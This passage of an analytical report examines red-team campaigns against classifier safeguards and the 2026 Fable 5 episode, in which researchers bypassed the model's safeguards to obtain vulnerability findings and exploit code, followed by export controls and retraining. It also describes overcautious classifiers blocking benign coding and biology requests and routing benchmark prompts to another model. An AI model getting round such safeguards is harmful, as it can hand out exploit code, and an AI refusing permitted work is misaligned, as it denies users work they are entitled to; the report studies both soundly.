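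The red-team results are good but are based on few vulnerabilities. Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system, and none found a universal jailbreak that answered all eight questions in enough detail. At the oldest system's rate of 13 vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries, 198,000 queries would have produced 3.7 on average, with about a 12% chance of producing one or none.

The conditions also changed between campaigns. Later participants got sample questions and grading criteria, and four of the eight target questions were new. Paid participants testing the system with two classifiers in sequence found no jailbreak that produced near-fully detailed answers to every question. Experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks, with considerable effort and automated tools, so whether a search fails depends on who is searching. All these tests concerned chemical,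 biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and their results may not predict those in other fields.

### The Fable 5 update

An update to Claude Fable 5 in the summer of 2026 shows how outside pressure can affect these decisions. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the US government put export controls on the model on 12 June, three days after its release. The government had learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed the model's safeguards. Fable 5 had identified several software vulnerabilities for the researchers and written code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone.

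Anthropic argued that the bypass was minor. In its own tests, weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could produce the same demonstration. It had also given Fable 5's classifiers an unusually large safety margin, so they deliberately block many requests that are probably benign. In Anthropic's view, the bypass only got requests within this margin past the classifiers and did not give access to the model's dangerous abilities.

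The company nevertheless trained a new classifier for the behaviour in Amazon's report. It says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It also says government researchers tested the old and new safeguards and considered both extremely strong. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and access resumed the next day.

The 99% figure is for one known technique, and testing against a known technique is the easiest of the five kinds of test. In its post, Anthropic doesn't report the detection rate for altered variants or the number of attempts used to calculate the figure.

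Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier flagged benign requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but didn't say how much more often. MeriTalk's *Commerce Lifts Export Restrictions on Anthropic AI Models* described the fallback to Claude Opus 4.8 for such requests as temporary, while Anthropic refined the safeguards. Users had also just lost the model for nearly three weeks. iTnews' *US removes curbs on Anthropic's latest Fable and Mythos AI models* described a letter in which the Commerce Department reserved the right to reimpose the controls. That gave Anthropic a strong reason to accept extra false positives.

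Fallbacks were already a problem at launch. In *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, DeepLearning.AI reported that independent testers couldn't fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some test prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8. On one benchmark, ProgramBench, the fallback rate was 100%. In *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), Axios reported that the founder of a company that routes requests between models said his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of such interventions.

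The episode also prompted Anthropic's draft framework for cyber jailbreaks. The framework scores each jailbreak on what it adds to existing tools, how many harmful tasks it works for, how little effort it needs and how easily others can find it. For the most severe class, Anthropic would start deploying preliminary defences as soon as it had confirmed the severity. A team could use similar scores to decide when to skip the slower stages of a release.

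Later updates reduced the blocking. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes one in which the company rewrote the classifier's constitution with advice from experts, generated new training data and retrained the classifier. In tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%. Anthropic says it verified that the classifier still generally flags harmful and dual-use research, but it doesn't give a detection rate, so readers can't tell whether the updated classifier misses more attacks than the old one.

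In September, Fable 5.1 reduced false positives for cybersecurity by 60%. ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 ‘sets a new standard for coding’* attributes part of this reduction to a policy change that lets the new model look for software vulnerabilities but not develop exploits for them. Much of the behaviour behind the June suspension was now permitted. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that the safeguards were still more likely to trigger than those of Claude Opus 5, and that the company had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak.

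Fable 5.2 followed in November. In early testing, it had about 60% fewer cybersecurity blocks and 40% fewer biology blocks than Fable 5.1 (Help Net Security, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, 2026). Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. Fewer blocks alone can't confirm this, since blocks also fall when a classifier misses more attacks or the policy permits more.
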